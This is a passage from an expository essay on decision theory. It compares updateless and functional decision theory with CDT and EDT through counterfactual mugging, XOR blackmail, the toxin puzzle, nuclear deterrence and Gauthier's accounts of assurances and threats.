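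This protects CDT from one argument, though it doesn't show that CDT is right. Yudkowsky and Soares could grant that a true theory might be self-effacing and still count it against a theory of *practical* reason that its followers keep needing to escape it. Schwarz replies that any theory can have this trouble in an unfavourable environment. If someone were determined to punish agents that follow functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an engineer would be wise not to build one. He separates the engineer's question of which decision procedure will earn an agent the most over its lifetime from the question of what an agent should choose once it is in a particular situation. Whether earnings are evidence about the second question depends partly on how one measures success, and Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors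 often leave this measure undefined. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed functional decision theory, but he still thinks that the man should pay the blackmailer his dollar.

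## The view that the whole policy should be chosen in advance

Schwarz's advice to the man facing blackmail starts from the moment the demand arrives. The man could instead ask which rule for answering such demands would have been best to choose before anyone made one, and follow it. This is the *policy view*, on which a rational agent chooses a whole policy using its initial beliefs, then does what that policy prescribes in each situation.

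The man can adopt a rule of paying or a rule of refusing. Let *r* be the probability that the blackmailer predicts him correctly, and suppose she makes her demand whenever she expects him to pay. A man who would pay receives the demand with probability *r* and loses $1. A man who would refuse receives it only when she predicts wrongly, with probability 1 − *r*, and is then ruined. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better rule only when *r* is above about 99.9999%. Against a less accurate blackmailer, the policy view recommends paying the $1, as Schwarz does. If she demanded $100,000 instead, the threshold would drop to about 91%.

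The disagreement begins when the blackmailer predicts accurately enough that refusing is the better policy. On the policy view, the man should then refuse, even though he can tell that she has made one of her rare mistakes and that refusing will ruin him.

### Updateless decision theory

The best-known form of the policy view is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong. According to LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility under the agent's *prior*, the beliefs it holds before it has observed anything. Agents that follow CDT or EDT instead look for the best action given the beliefs they hold when they act.

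A UDT agent could do all its deliberating before its first observation. It lists every policy it could follow and uses its prior to compute the expected value of each one, counting all the consequences of having that policy, including how predictors respond to it. It then picks the policy with the highest expected value. When an observation arrives, the agent takes the action that the policy gives for it, without updating the probabilities used in the calculation.

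McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected value of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*).

*E* is a complete history of how things might go, *U*(*E*) is its value to the agent, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*. The sum runs over all possible histories. The agent chooses the policy with the highest total, *f*\*, and responds to an observation *X* with the action *f*\*(*X*). It needs to find *f*\* only once, as long as it remembers the result. Even one search is difficult for a real agent, because two actions and twenty possible observations already make about a million policies.

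Dai thinks of the world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision procedure at certain points. To find *M*, the agent has to judge how that program would run if its own procedure gave different outputs. Dai calls this ability a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it would work.

UDT drops the requirement of subgame perfection. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, revenge only adds to her losses, so her threat fails the requirement, as the monopolist's price war does. Suppose the theft costs Alice $100 and revenge costs her another $300. If her readiness to take revenge cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 1%, it reduces her expected loss from $50 to $4. A UDT agent in her place would take revenge if Bob stole anyway.

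### Counterfactual mugging

Alice gains from her policy because Bob usually leaves her alone. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent that is asked to pay when it has gained nothing and never will. Omega, an honest and extremely good predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it landed heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. The agent had never heard of this game before Omega explained it, so it could not sign a contract or prepare in any other way, and it will never meet Omega again.

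Followers of CDT and EDT both keep their money. They know the coin landed tails, so paying would not cause them to receive $10,000 or give them evidence that they will.

A UDT agent computes the value of each policy by its prior, in which heads and tails are equally likely. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. So the agent pays. Dai gets the same difference from a short program in which the agent starts with $100 (in his version, the request comes on heads). An agent that would pay finishes with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse finishes with $100 however the coin lands.

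If Omega predicts correctly with probability *r*, the policy of paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 dollars on average. The policy of refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*) dollars, because Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is therefore the better policy when Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%. As in Newcomb's problem, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small sum to the large one. At an accuracy of 99%, paying is worth $4,900 on average and refusing is worth $50.

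A one-boxer who leaves $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb gets $1 million, and a hitchhiker who pays in town has survived, but an agent that pays Omega loses $100 and gets nothing in return. In a postscript, Nesov makes the case harder by asking the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic and was almost certain to land tails. Almost no version of the agent then collects the $10,000. He leaves the reader to decide whether paying still counts as winning.

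Defenders of paying usually point to what followers of the other theories would choose before the toss. LessWrong describes CDT and EDT as *dynamically inconsistent*, because their followers would agree in advance to pay and then refuse when the time came. The two theories differ in how late their followers would still commit to paying. If Omega makes its forecast by scanning the agent and then simulating it, a CDT agent will commit only before the scan, since it sees no way to affect the simulation afterwards. An EDT agent will still commit after the scan, as long as it doesn't know how the coin landed and regards its choice as evidence about the simulation's. A UDT agent doesn't need to commit, because it behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never thought about.

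This also removes one reason for an agent to rewrite itself, as the CDT agent did on Tuesday. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when agents that follow versions of UDT would keep their properties over time.

### How an updateless agent learns

A UDT agent still responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent answers one half at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would give the same answers. The UDT agent chooses 4/9 as its answer after one red ball because that choice affects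 its score only in the sequences of draws that begin with red.

The same reasoning applies whenever the value of a possible world depends only on what the agent does in that world. The worlds then fall into groups, one for each observation, and the action the policy assigns to an observation affects only that observation's group. Within a group, updating multiplies every probability by the same factor, so it cannot change which action is best. An agent can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best action after each observation, as an ordinary updating agent does.

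A counterfactual predictor breaks this separation. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy for tails determines both what it loses if the coin lands tails and what it wins if the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on seeing tails no longer counts the payoff in the heads world, even though its policy for tails affects that payoff.

### From single actions to whole policies

In Dai's first version of the theory, which LessWrong calls UDT 1.0, an agent that observes *X* asks which action in response to *X* would be best by its prior, rather than comparing whole policies. In McAllister's notation, it uses a probability *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) for each possible response *Y* to that one observation, and treats its responses to all other observations as part of its uncertainty. Dai later found that choosing each action this way doesn't always produce the best policy overall. He had assumed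 it would, because the agent would take into account that all its choices come from the same procedure.

In an example from LessWrong, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed, and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. She also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and she pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent sees heads, and let *q* be the probability it assigns to having chosen $20 if it had seen tails. Choosing $20 is then worth 20*q* dollars on average, and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so the agent chooses $10 if *q* is below one third. If it has the corresponding belief when it sees tails, it chooses $10 then too. Each choice is the best response to the other, but the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

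A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four policies. Asking for $10 both times is worth $10, asking for $20 both times is worth $20, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent therefore asks for $20 both times, whatever it previously expected itself to do.

The choices on heads and on tails are like moves by two players who want the same thing. This game has two Nash equilibria, one worth $10 and one worth $20, and the players cannot get from the worse one to the better one by changing only one move. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once can change both.

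### The formula for functional decision theory

While Dai was working on UDT, Yudkowsky was developing a related theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he condenses it into the advice to choose as though one controlled the output of a computation. Functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Soares set out in 2017, is a later version of that idea. An agent that follows it picks the act *a* that maximises

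E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

As before, *V* is the value of the outcome and *x* is what the agent has observed. *P* is the agent's probability distribution. *G* is a graph of what depends on what, and it includes mathematical facts as well as physical events. One of these facts is FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), the output of the agent's own decision procedure when given *P*, *G* and *x*. The do operator sets this output to *a* and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the agent's act and the forecast of any predictor who worked out what the procedure would return.

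In CDT's expression, E(*V* | *x*, do(*a*)), the agent uses *x* as evidence about which world it is in. In FDT's expression, *x* is only an input to the procedure. It determines which output the agent is setting, but the calculation still includes worlds where the agent never observes *x*. An FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging because setting the output for tails to "pay" costs it $100 if the coin lands tails and brings in $10,000 if it lands heads. In Transparent Newcomb, as Schwarz explains, an FDT agent looking at a full box has to consider that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty.

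As written, the formula ranks actions, like UDT 1.0. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranks whole policies, though the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. FDT and UDT differ more in how they connect a choice to its consequences. FDT follows CDT in intervening on a graph, while UDT is more like EDT and uses what the agent would expect to happen given that it has a certain policy. FDT therefore needs an account of what the world would be like if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and there is no generally accepted account of this.

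### Cohesive and policy-based theories

An agent can choose by policy without treating itself as a mathematical function. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham discusses agents who would gain by binding themselves in advance but cannot. He describes *cohesive decision theory*, under which an agent should perform the act prescribed by the strategy with the highest expected utility given the agent's initial beliefs. The agent can calculate expected utility in the evidential or the causal way, so there are cohesive versions of both EDT and CDT. Under both, as under UDT, the agent should act on its part of the best overall strategy.

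Barnett's Oxford student thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, stays closer to CDT. Barnett thinks that CDT is right to look only at causal dependence, but that it gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem because it neglects predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent would act. Policy-based CDT adds a node for the agent's policy to the causal graph. If the policy is a cause of both the forecast and the act, setting the policy changes both. The agent can then take one box for causal reasons, without imagining that a mathematical function has a different output.

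Barnett's theory needs an account of what a policy is and when it begins to exist, since a policy the agent adopts after the forecast cannot have caused it. An agent following a causal theory with a starting point after Omega's scan would not pay in counterfactual mugging, for the same reason that a CDT agent refuses to commit itself at that stage. An evidential theory can have a starting point after the scan, as long as it comes before the agent learns how the coin landed. Barnett accepts that ignoring what one has observed is counterintuitive, but argues that it helps when an agent has to give reliable assurances, as Parfit's traveller does.

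### XOR blackmail

An agent that follows the policy view sometimes refuses to pay even when paying would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she got a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she would pay, or if it has termites and she would refuse. The letter explains all this. The case is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

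A follower of EDT who receives the letter pays, because she can then infer that the house is sound and she has lost only $1,000. If she refused, she could infer that it has termites and she has lost $1,000,000. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

On the policy view, the homeowner compares the two policies as if no letter had come yet. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the prior probability of termites is 1%.

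| Policy | If the house is sound | If the house has termites | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | no letter, loses nothing | letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

She should refuse, because the house is equally likely to have termites under either policy. Among 1,000 homeowners who would pay, ten have termites, and the other 990 receive letters and pay. Among 1,000 who would refuse, ten have termites, and only those ten receive letters. The payers who receive letters have no termites because of how the predictor chose whom to write to, not because paying saved their houses.

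The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect which policy is better. Whatever the accuracy, a homeowner who would refuse to pay loses $10,000 on average, and one who would pay loses the same amount plus $1,000 whenever she receives a letter. With a 99% accurate predictor, the extra loss averages $980.20. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the prediction determines whether there is a $10,000 prize, so paying is worthwhile if the predictor is accurate enough.

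UDT recommends refusing even though it treats consequences much as EDT does. Before a letter arrives, whether the homeowner would pay is no evidence about termites. Paying becomes evidence of a sound house only once she takes the letter into account, and a UDT agent doesn't update on the letter.

### Running policies through a problem

Someone who thinks that only open options matter could accept all of these calculations. They might say that UDT identifies the best policy and CDT or EDT identifies the best action, and that these are answers to different questions. The philosopher William MacAskill takes a similar position on the prisoner's dilemma, where he thinks defecting can be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind *Understanding Trust*, argues against this compromise in his essay *Coherent Care*, published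 on 27 February 2026.

Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by giving an agent's beliefs and the actions open to it. Demski calls this description a *decision-point*, and defines a *decision procedure* as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. He reserves the term *decision problem* for a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, along with how good that world is for the agent. This function may involve chance. It cannot read the procedure's source code, but it can call the procedure at as many decision-points as it needs.

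Transparent Newcomb under rule A is easy to write in this form. The function calls the procedure with "the large box is full" as the observation. If the procedure returns "leave the small box", the function fills the large box, and otherwise it leaves it empty. It then calls the procedure with whatever the agent really sees, and counts the money. We can run any procedure through this function and compare the results. CDT's procedure earns $1,000 and UDT's earns $1,000,000. The choice that a CDT agent never gets to make is the answer to the function's first call, and it determines the rest of the run. (Demski's own example states rule A but then argues about an empty box, which matters only under rule B. His general argument doesn't depend on this.)

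#### Observation calibration

Some familiar cases cannot be set up in this way for every agent. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. The agent would like to smoke, and knows that smokers get cancer more often. CDT recommends smoking. But if everyone in the population follows CDT, everyone smokes, whether or not they have the lesion, and smoking is no longer associated with cancer. A CDT agent who knows this cannot believe the statistics, or cannot believe they apply to it. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent false beliefs about its situation and then blame it for choosing badly.

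He proposes a test for this. A decision problem is *observation-calibrated* for a given procedure if each call gives the procedure an observation and beliefs that match the true probabilities, given that observation, in the worlds the problem produces when it runs that procedure. The procedure carries no memory between calls. The test does not restrict the beliefs supplied with an observation that has zero probability.

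The Smoking Lesion problem fails this test for CDT because its statistics don't hold for CDT agents. Transparent Newcomb passes because a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor never sees a full box, so there is no true probability that its beliefs about that situation could contradict. The predictor can still consider what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

The test again raises EDT's problem with zero-probability acts, because an agent with accurate beliefs about itself assigns zero probability to anything it will not do. Demski prefers to address this with a trembling hand, which gives every available act a small positive probability.

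If observation calibration is the right test and average results are the right way to compare procedures, then UDT's answers in Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging are better. Demski also considers a stricter test, which requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all calls, including those the predictor makes when it is only imagining a situation. That test favours agents that update. Demski prefers observation calibration because it appears to allow a wider range of problems, though he says he might come to think the two tests are equally general.

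#### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Demski credits the main idea of his argument to Nate Soares's essay *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. Under rule B, a perfect predictor fills the large box if the agent would walk away with nothing on finding it empty. If an agent facing an empty box takes the $1,000, the situation is consistent, because the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. If the agent would walk away, the situation is contradictory, because the predictor would have filled the box. On Soares's approach, this contradiction is a reason to walk away. An agent that would do so never faces an empty box, so it never actually gives up the $1,000.

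In Demski's terms, no run of the problem with that agent produces a world with an empty box, so we can't criticise the agent for losing money there. He thinks it usually counts in a procedure's favour if a bad situation can't arise when an agent uses it, though he allows exceptions.

This defence works only if the predictor is perfect. If she can make mistakes, the argument for the agent's policy must rest on the average over all runs, and people who care only about the options still open refuse to make that comparison. Schwarz could say that Demski has given a precise account of the engineer's question but left the agent's question open.

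Demski's reply compares an agent's decisions to the parts of an animal, which serve common purposes, such as finding food and moving through water, and mostly do not work against each other. He thinks an agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, and that good advice should not set them against each other. An agent that would accept a loss to restrain its own later choices is in conflict with itself.

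Demski allows that an agent could coherently refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Such an agent might care only about money in the real world, so learning how the coin landed would tell it which world it cares about. Its choices before and after the toss would then serve different goals. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this part of the theory.

### Which prior?

Demski concedes that UDT has a serious drawback. For any observation-calibrated problem, some procedure is best by UDT's standard, but no single procedure is best for all such problems. An agent needs a prior to find the best policy, and the problem does not supply one. CDT and EDT require less, because agents who follow them can choose using only their present beliefs (plus some causal information, for CDT).

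Whether UDT recommends paying in counterfactual mugging depends on the prior. If the prior gives heads a probability of *h* and the predictor is perfect, the policy of paying is worth 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*) dollars. This is positive when *h* is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that starts out certain of tails therefore follows UDT correctly when it refuses to pay. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of one half in Nesov's calculation comes from. The agent hears about the toss only after it is over, so it never wondered how that particular coin would land.

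Deciding which mathematical facts a prior should contain is even harder. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, it rewards agents who would have paid had it been odd. If Omega uses the first digit, 3, paying seems foolish, since any sensible agent already knows that this digit is odd. If Omega uses the trillionth digit, an agent might start out giving odd and even equal chances. Its policy would then be to pay, even after it had calculated that the digit is odd. UDT does not determine how much arithmetic the agent should know at the start.

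The prior also has to cover which predictors the agent might meet. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise Omega, then with Nesov's sums a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p* dollars. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Another reader objected that once Omega has appeared, the agent has no reason to worry about No-mega. But disregarding No-mega for that reason means updating on having met Omega. A UDT agent can disregard No-mega only if its prior makes such a predictor unlikely.

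Demski thinks the drawback is small for agents that have a built-in prior, as many theoretical models do. It is larger for an agent whose concepts change as it learns, because its original prior may be unable to describe the situations it later faces. He suggests that the problem could include a prior for such an agent along with its current beliefs, but this leaves open what that prior should be.

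One answer is to use the beliefs the agent had when it adopted UDT. If it already knew by then how a coin had landed, it would refuse to pay for that toss, but it would pay for tosses whose results it learned later. Its choices would depend on when it adopted UDT, much as the choices of a CDT agent's successor depend on when the CDT agent wrote it.

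## The view that adopted plans bind later choices

A more modest view than UDT is that a later choice can be rational because it carries out a plan that the agent actually adopted and had good reason to adopt. A UDT agent, by contrast, pays Omega under a policy that it may never have thought about. On the more modest view, the traveller should pay once he is in town, because he sincerely promised to pay and the promise got him rescued. It is difficult to say which plans bind later choices in this way, since hardly anyone thinks that an agent should carry out every plan that once looked good.

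### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a man a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight, a brain scanner that makes no mistakes checks for the intention. If it finds the intention, he is paid by ten the next morning, hours before he is due to drink. He keeps the money even if he then changes his mind and doesn't drink the toxin.

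When the man thinks about midnight, he sees that getting rich this way is harder than it looked. If he plans to form the intention to drink the toxin and drop it after the scan, he does not intend to drink it. At most, he intends to form that intention. The billionaire's terms forbid him to create outside incentives to drink, such as arranging that, if he doesn't, a contract will give all his assets to a political party he dislikes or a hired killer will kill him. The terms also forbid hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

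Kavka thinks the man has trouble because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. It is not a command to oneself, which he could simply give at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to *intend* to drink, but not a reason to drink, because whether he gets the money will already be settled by the afternoon. The illness is a reason not to drink. A man who sees this cannot intend to drink, just as he could not believe something merely because someone had offered to pay him to. Rudy-Hiller (2019) writes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers of action usually agree that the puzzle reveals some constraint on forming intentions, but disagree about what it is.

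The driver in the desert wants to know what the traveller will do, whereas the billionaire pays for a state of mind. This difference matters little if people can intend only what they expect to do. The billionaire then pays people who expect, at midnight, that they will drink the toxin even with the money in the bank. Someone who would refuse to drink once the money had arrived never receives it, so that refusal is an off-path choice.

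The scanner doesn't have to be perfect. Wapner (2024) considers the offer with a lie detector and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70% to 80%. Suppose a scanner reads intentions correctly 75% of the time, and a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Someone who intends to drink and then drinks averages $740,000, while someone who never intends to averages $250,000. Drinking is the better policy whenever accuracy is above 50.5%.

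### Threats that would be wrong to carry out

The toxin puzzle grew out of earlier work on nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It has to mean the threat, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race. So the nation has conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

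Kavka argues that the nation is nevertheless right to form the intention, since doing so will very probably prevent a catastrophe. He calls deterrent intentions *self-stultifying*, meaning that if they work, there is never an occasion to carry them out. Their value lies in what he calls *autonomous effects*, which an intention has whether or not anyone performs the intended act. The $100 that the predictor pays in the game with L and R is an autonomous effect.

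A rational and morally good leader cannot form this intention, for the same reason that the man in the toxin puzzle cannot intend to drink the toxin. A vengeful leader could form it. Kavka concludes that a good leader might therefore have a duty to try to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that would make him care more about revenge than about innocent lives. He suspects that we admire a leader who sincerely tries and fails more than one who succeeds or one who refuses to try.

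The paradox also arises for an agent who cares only about its own interests. A small country may deter an invasion if it is disposed to resist even when doing so would be suicidal. The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Devil's Bargains* that the moral and self-interested versions can coincide, because if an aim is urgent enough, it would be morally wrong to pursue it irrationally.

Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), sorts the responses by how they connect the threat to the act. Anthony Kenny argues that threatening to use nuclear weapons is impermissible because using them is impermissible. Kavka and Lewis reject this connection, holding that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. Gauthier keeps the connection but, unlike Kenny, reasons from the intention to the act. In his 1984 paper on deterrence, he argues that if it is rational to adopt the intention to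 retaliate, it is rational to retaliate.

### Resolute choice and Gauthier's first account

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a general form of this idea, *resolute choice*, in a 1990 book. A *sophisticated* chooser adopts only plans that she expects she will want to carry out when the time comes. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then carries it out. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe a strong version, in which how she ranks her options when she acts should depend on how she ranked them when she adopted the plan.

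A resolute chooser can earn the billionaire's million. She expects to drink the toxin, so she can intend to, and the next afternoon she drinks it. If she leads the nation in the deterrence case and applies the same rule, she retaliates. One objection, in the MIT notes, is that strong resolution leaves the agent too little to do at the time of action, as if she were a machine locked into a plan. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks resolution keeps people from changing their choices when they come to value their options differently.

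Gauthier's first account lets an agent reconsider its plans in more cases. As he restates it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), an agent deciding whether to carry out a plan should do so if adopting the plan was rational given what it knew then. It may drop the plan if it now thinks it had no good reason to adopt it, or if the circumstances are very different from those it expected.

Neither exception helps an agent whose well-judged threat has failed, because the agent allowed for failure when it made the threat. In Bonanno's example, the monopolist makes $5 million a year if the rival stays out, $2 million if they share the market, and nothing in a price war. If threatening a price war keeps the rival out with probability *p*, the threat is worth 5*p* million dollars a year on average, so making it is a better plan than sharing the market whenever *p* is above 40%. On Gauthier's first account,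 if the rival enters anyway, the monopolist should start the price war and give up the $2 million it could still make by sharing.

Gauthier judges acts this way because he thinks an agent's methods of deliberation should serve its aims. An agent that always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on cannot make certain commitments, and its life goes worse as a result. He thinks a method is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, through both the acts it selects and the commitments it makes possible. On this view, an act is rational if a rational method selects it, even when another act would have had better consequences.

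Gauthier defends drinking the toxin with another story. Suppose the billionaire would accept proof of intention from a man who had himself strapped to a couch before midnight, with a tube in his mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. For a million dollars, most people would put up with the uncomfortable night as well as the illness. But someone who simply made up his mind to drink would get the same money and sleep better, so Gauthier concludes that this is the rational thing to do. His opponents agree that it would be worth making up one's mind to drink, if one could, but deny that this gives anyone a reason to drink when the time comes. They doubt that a clear-headed person can make up his mind to drink without such a reason.

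### Looking back from the end of the plan

Bratman also thinks that plans have some authority over later choices, but for different reasons. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he starts from the fact that people have little time and attention for reasoning and need to predict their own actions. They could not organise their lives if they reopened every question whenever it came up. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he infers a presumption in favour of keeping to a plan, even for someone who has stopped to reconsider it. This presumption normally gives way if the person now prefers another option, and he calls sticking to the plan regardless "policy worship".

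Bratman's main example is someone who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. When she is offered a second glass, she briefly prefers to drink it. He thinks it can still be rational for her to refuse, because she knows she would regret drinking it and be glad to have refused. In the MIT notes, this *no-regret condition* requires that, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it.

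The man with the toxin fails this test. By the end of the next day he will have the million whether or not he drank, and if he drank he will also have been ill. He has no reason to be glad he kept to his plan, so he should not drink. A leader who has retaliated also fails, because he looks back on millions of pointless deaths. Even the hitchhiker fails if he cares only about his life and his money, because paying has left him $1,000 poorer and no safer. The no-regret condition supports keeping to a plan despite a passing temptation, but not when the plan's whole benefit has arrived before the time comes to carry it out, as happens when a predictor rewards the plan in advance.

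In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Edward Hinchman gives a counterexample to Bratman's condition and proposes that commitment depends on a person's trust in himself. He keeps the idea of a later standpoint from which the agent looks back on both the intention and the act.

### Assurances and threats

Gauthier came to think that his first account was wrong about threats. In his revised account, the agent still looks back, but compares carrying out the commitment with never having made one.

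He introduces it with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both farms together, but the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he gains nothing by helping her. The neighbour will help only if he can sincerely assure her that he will help in return. If he at each point chooses whatever is best for him from then on, he cannot give this assurance, and each of them harvests alone.

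Some assurances need not be kept. Suppose someone promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow, whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little, he may break the promise, because he would have done better to promise nothing. But suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object that is worth more than that to him, and the owner would have sold it for $50. The buyer should pay the full $100 even if he could get away without paying. He could have made a lower offer, but he is still better off than if he had made none, and nobody would trade with a person who paid only when he still thought he had made the best possible offer.

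Gauthier turns these judgements into a procedure. Let *C* be the best result the agent can now expect if it acts in line with its commitment, and let *N* be the result it would have expected if it had made no commitment at all. If *C* is at least as large as *N*, the agent should keep the commitment. If *C* is smaller, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and the agent should take whatever option is now best. For the traveller, the man with the toxin and the monopolist, the comparison looks like this:

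| Situation | *N*: no commitment | *C*: carry it out | Abandon it | Revised account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller is in town | $0 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| The million is in the bank | $0 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | Drink |
| The rival has entered the market | $2 million | $0 | $2 million | Share the market |

The procedure tests only whether the traveller is better off than he would have been in the desert without a promise. It does not compare *C* with breaking the promise, although he would do better by breaking it.

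Threats fail the comparison because the agent has to carry them out only when they haven't worked. When an assurance works, the agent has to make a sacrifice, but by then it has received what it wanted. If the monopolist has to decide whether to start a price war, the rival has already ignored its threat, so the monopolist would bear the cost of the war without having gained anything from the threat. Gauthier concludes that it is not normally rational to carry out a failed threat. An agent who knows this about itself cannot sincerely make the threat, so the rival enters and the monopolist has to share the market.

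Gauthier changed his mind because an agent that made a threat believing this was its best option learns, when the threat fails, that it would have done better without it. If it retaliates anyway, it ignores what it has learned. A defender of the first account could reply that the agent took the risk of failure into account from the start, so the failure doesn't show that the threat was a bad choice. Gauthier accepts that the original decision may have been reasonable, even if the agent expected to fail, but he no longer thinks that this justifies making things worse by retaliating.

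#### Assurances that involve a gamble

The revised account also rules out some useful assurances. In Gauthier's example, exchanging help gives the first farmer an 80% chance of a payoff of 8 and a 20% chance of 0. Harvesting alone gives him 5. His average payoff from an exchange is 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5 by promising nothing, so he would break it. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he does not, and 9 if they work separately. Since there is an 80% chance that he will keep his promise, her expected payoff from helping him is only 8, so she refuses and he gets 5.

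Counterfactual mugging has the same structure if the agent can promise before the toss to pay on tails. The plan has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, so under Gauthier's first account the agent should pay if the coin lands tails. Under his revised account it should refuse, because paying would leave it $100 worse off than if it had made no plan. In Nesov's original version, the agent has never adopted a plan to pay, so neither account gives it a reason to pay.

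#### Policies of making threats

Gauthier argues that carrying out a failed threat can be rational when the threat is part of a policy. Suppose the monopolist operates in ten towns, each with its own possible rival, and adopts a policy of threatening to fight any rival that enters. Nine stay out and one enters. If the monopolist fights that one, it makes $45 million a year from the other nine towns and nothing from the tenth. Without the policy, it would have shared all ten markets and made $20 million a year. Because the monopolist is better off than if it had never adopted the policy, Gauthier counts fighting in the tenth town as rational, even if it does nothing for the monopolist's reputation.

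This does not work for what Gauthier calls *apocalyptic threats*, which would bring disaster on the agent that carried them out. The harm from a nuclear war would outweigh everything a nation had gained, or could hope to gain, from a policy of making threats. A rational agent therefore cannot sincerely adopt a policy that includes such a threat, however likely the threat is to succeed. Gauthier had earlier defended the rationality of deterrence, and he acknowledges that it has limits he had not recognised.

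### Dispositions that predictors reward

The distinction between assurances and threats separates the two versions of Transparent Newcomb. Suppose an agent can adopt a plan before the predictor examines it. To get the $1,000,000 under rule A, the agent must plan to leave the small box behind if the large one is full. If it then sees a full box, carrying out the plan gives it $1,000,000, compared with the $1,000 it would have had without a plan, so the revised account supports the plan.

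Under rule B, the agent needs a plan to leave the small box behind when the large one is *empty*. If it saw the large box empty, carrying out the plan would give it nothing, compared with $1,000 without a plan. Under the revised account, it should therefore take the small box. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets $1,000 instead of the $1,001,000 it would have got with the plan.

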